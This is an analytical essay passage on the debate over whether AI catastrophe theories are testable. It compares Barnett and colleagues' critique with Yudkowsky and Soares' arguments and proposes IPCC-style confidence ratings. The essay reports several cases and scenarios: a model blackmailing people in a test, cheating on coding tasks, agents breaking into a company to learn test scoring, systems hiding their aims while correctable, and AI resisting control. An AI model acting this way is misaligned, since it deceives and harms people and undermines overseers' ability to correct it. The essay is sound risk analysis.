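*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) calls the theory that AI will lead to doom untestable. Its authors founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute. They compare counting an AI's possible motives to counting a colleague's possible motives for bringing cookies to the office. Most of those motives are not generous, yet nobody concludes that the colleague is a poisoner. Counting motives tells us little unless they are all about equally likely. Something like this is true of molecules because they move randomly, but training is designed to favour some behaviour over the rest. The authors also argue that natural selection shapes a brain only through the genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly.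 They think human learning is a closer comparison, and people raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest usually come to condemn it.

That is a good objection to "vanishingly unlikely", but it does not show that training produces the intended motives. Learning also leaves people with motives their teachers never intended, and in the reward-model experiments, training favoured the wrong behaviour even when the target was explicit.

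Yudkowsky and Soares also see signs of alien drives in today's systems, citing a model that blackmailed people in a test and another that cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are human behaviour, and that millions of ordinary conversations show nothing like a plot to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because developers trained the models to appear friendly. They have a point, since a system that hid its aims would behave well while people could still correct it. But if good behaviour today is weak evidence either way, their theory makes few predictions that could be proved wrong before the catastrophe it predicts.

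The Hugging Face attack does not settle this, because it supports a step that both sides accept, and they disagree about the later ones. Agents that break into a company to learn how a test scores them are pursuing something their designers did not want, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking, the pursuit of a high score by unintended means, among the most plausible risks.

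The conditional part of the argument rates highest on the IPCC's confidence scale. If a system far more capable than people had aims incompatible with their survival and no one could stop it, people would probably not survive, and few critics dispute that. The claim that training will produce such a system rests on limited evidence and little agreement, which allows low confidence at most. Assessors could report this outcome as one they cannot rule out, without giving it a probability, as with the collapse of an ice sheet.

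Evidence about the pace of change could narrow the disagreement over whether developers get only one try. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through many intermediate stages in which they can resist control in some situations but not others, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They expect developers to find and fix problems at each stage, just as developers have made chatbots follow instructions better with each version. That is less likely to work if AI speeds up AI research and shortens the stages.
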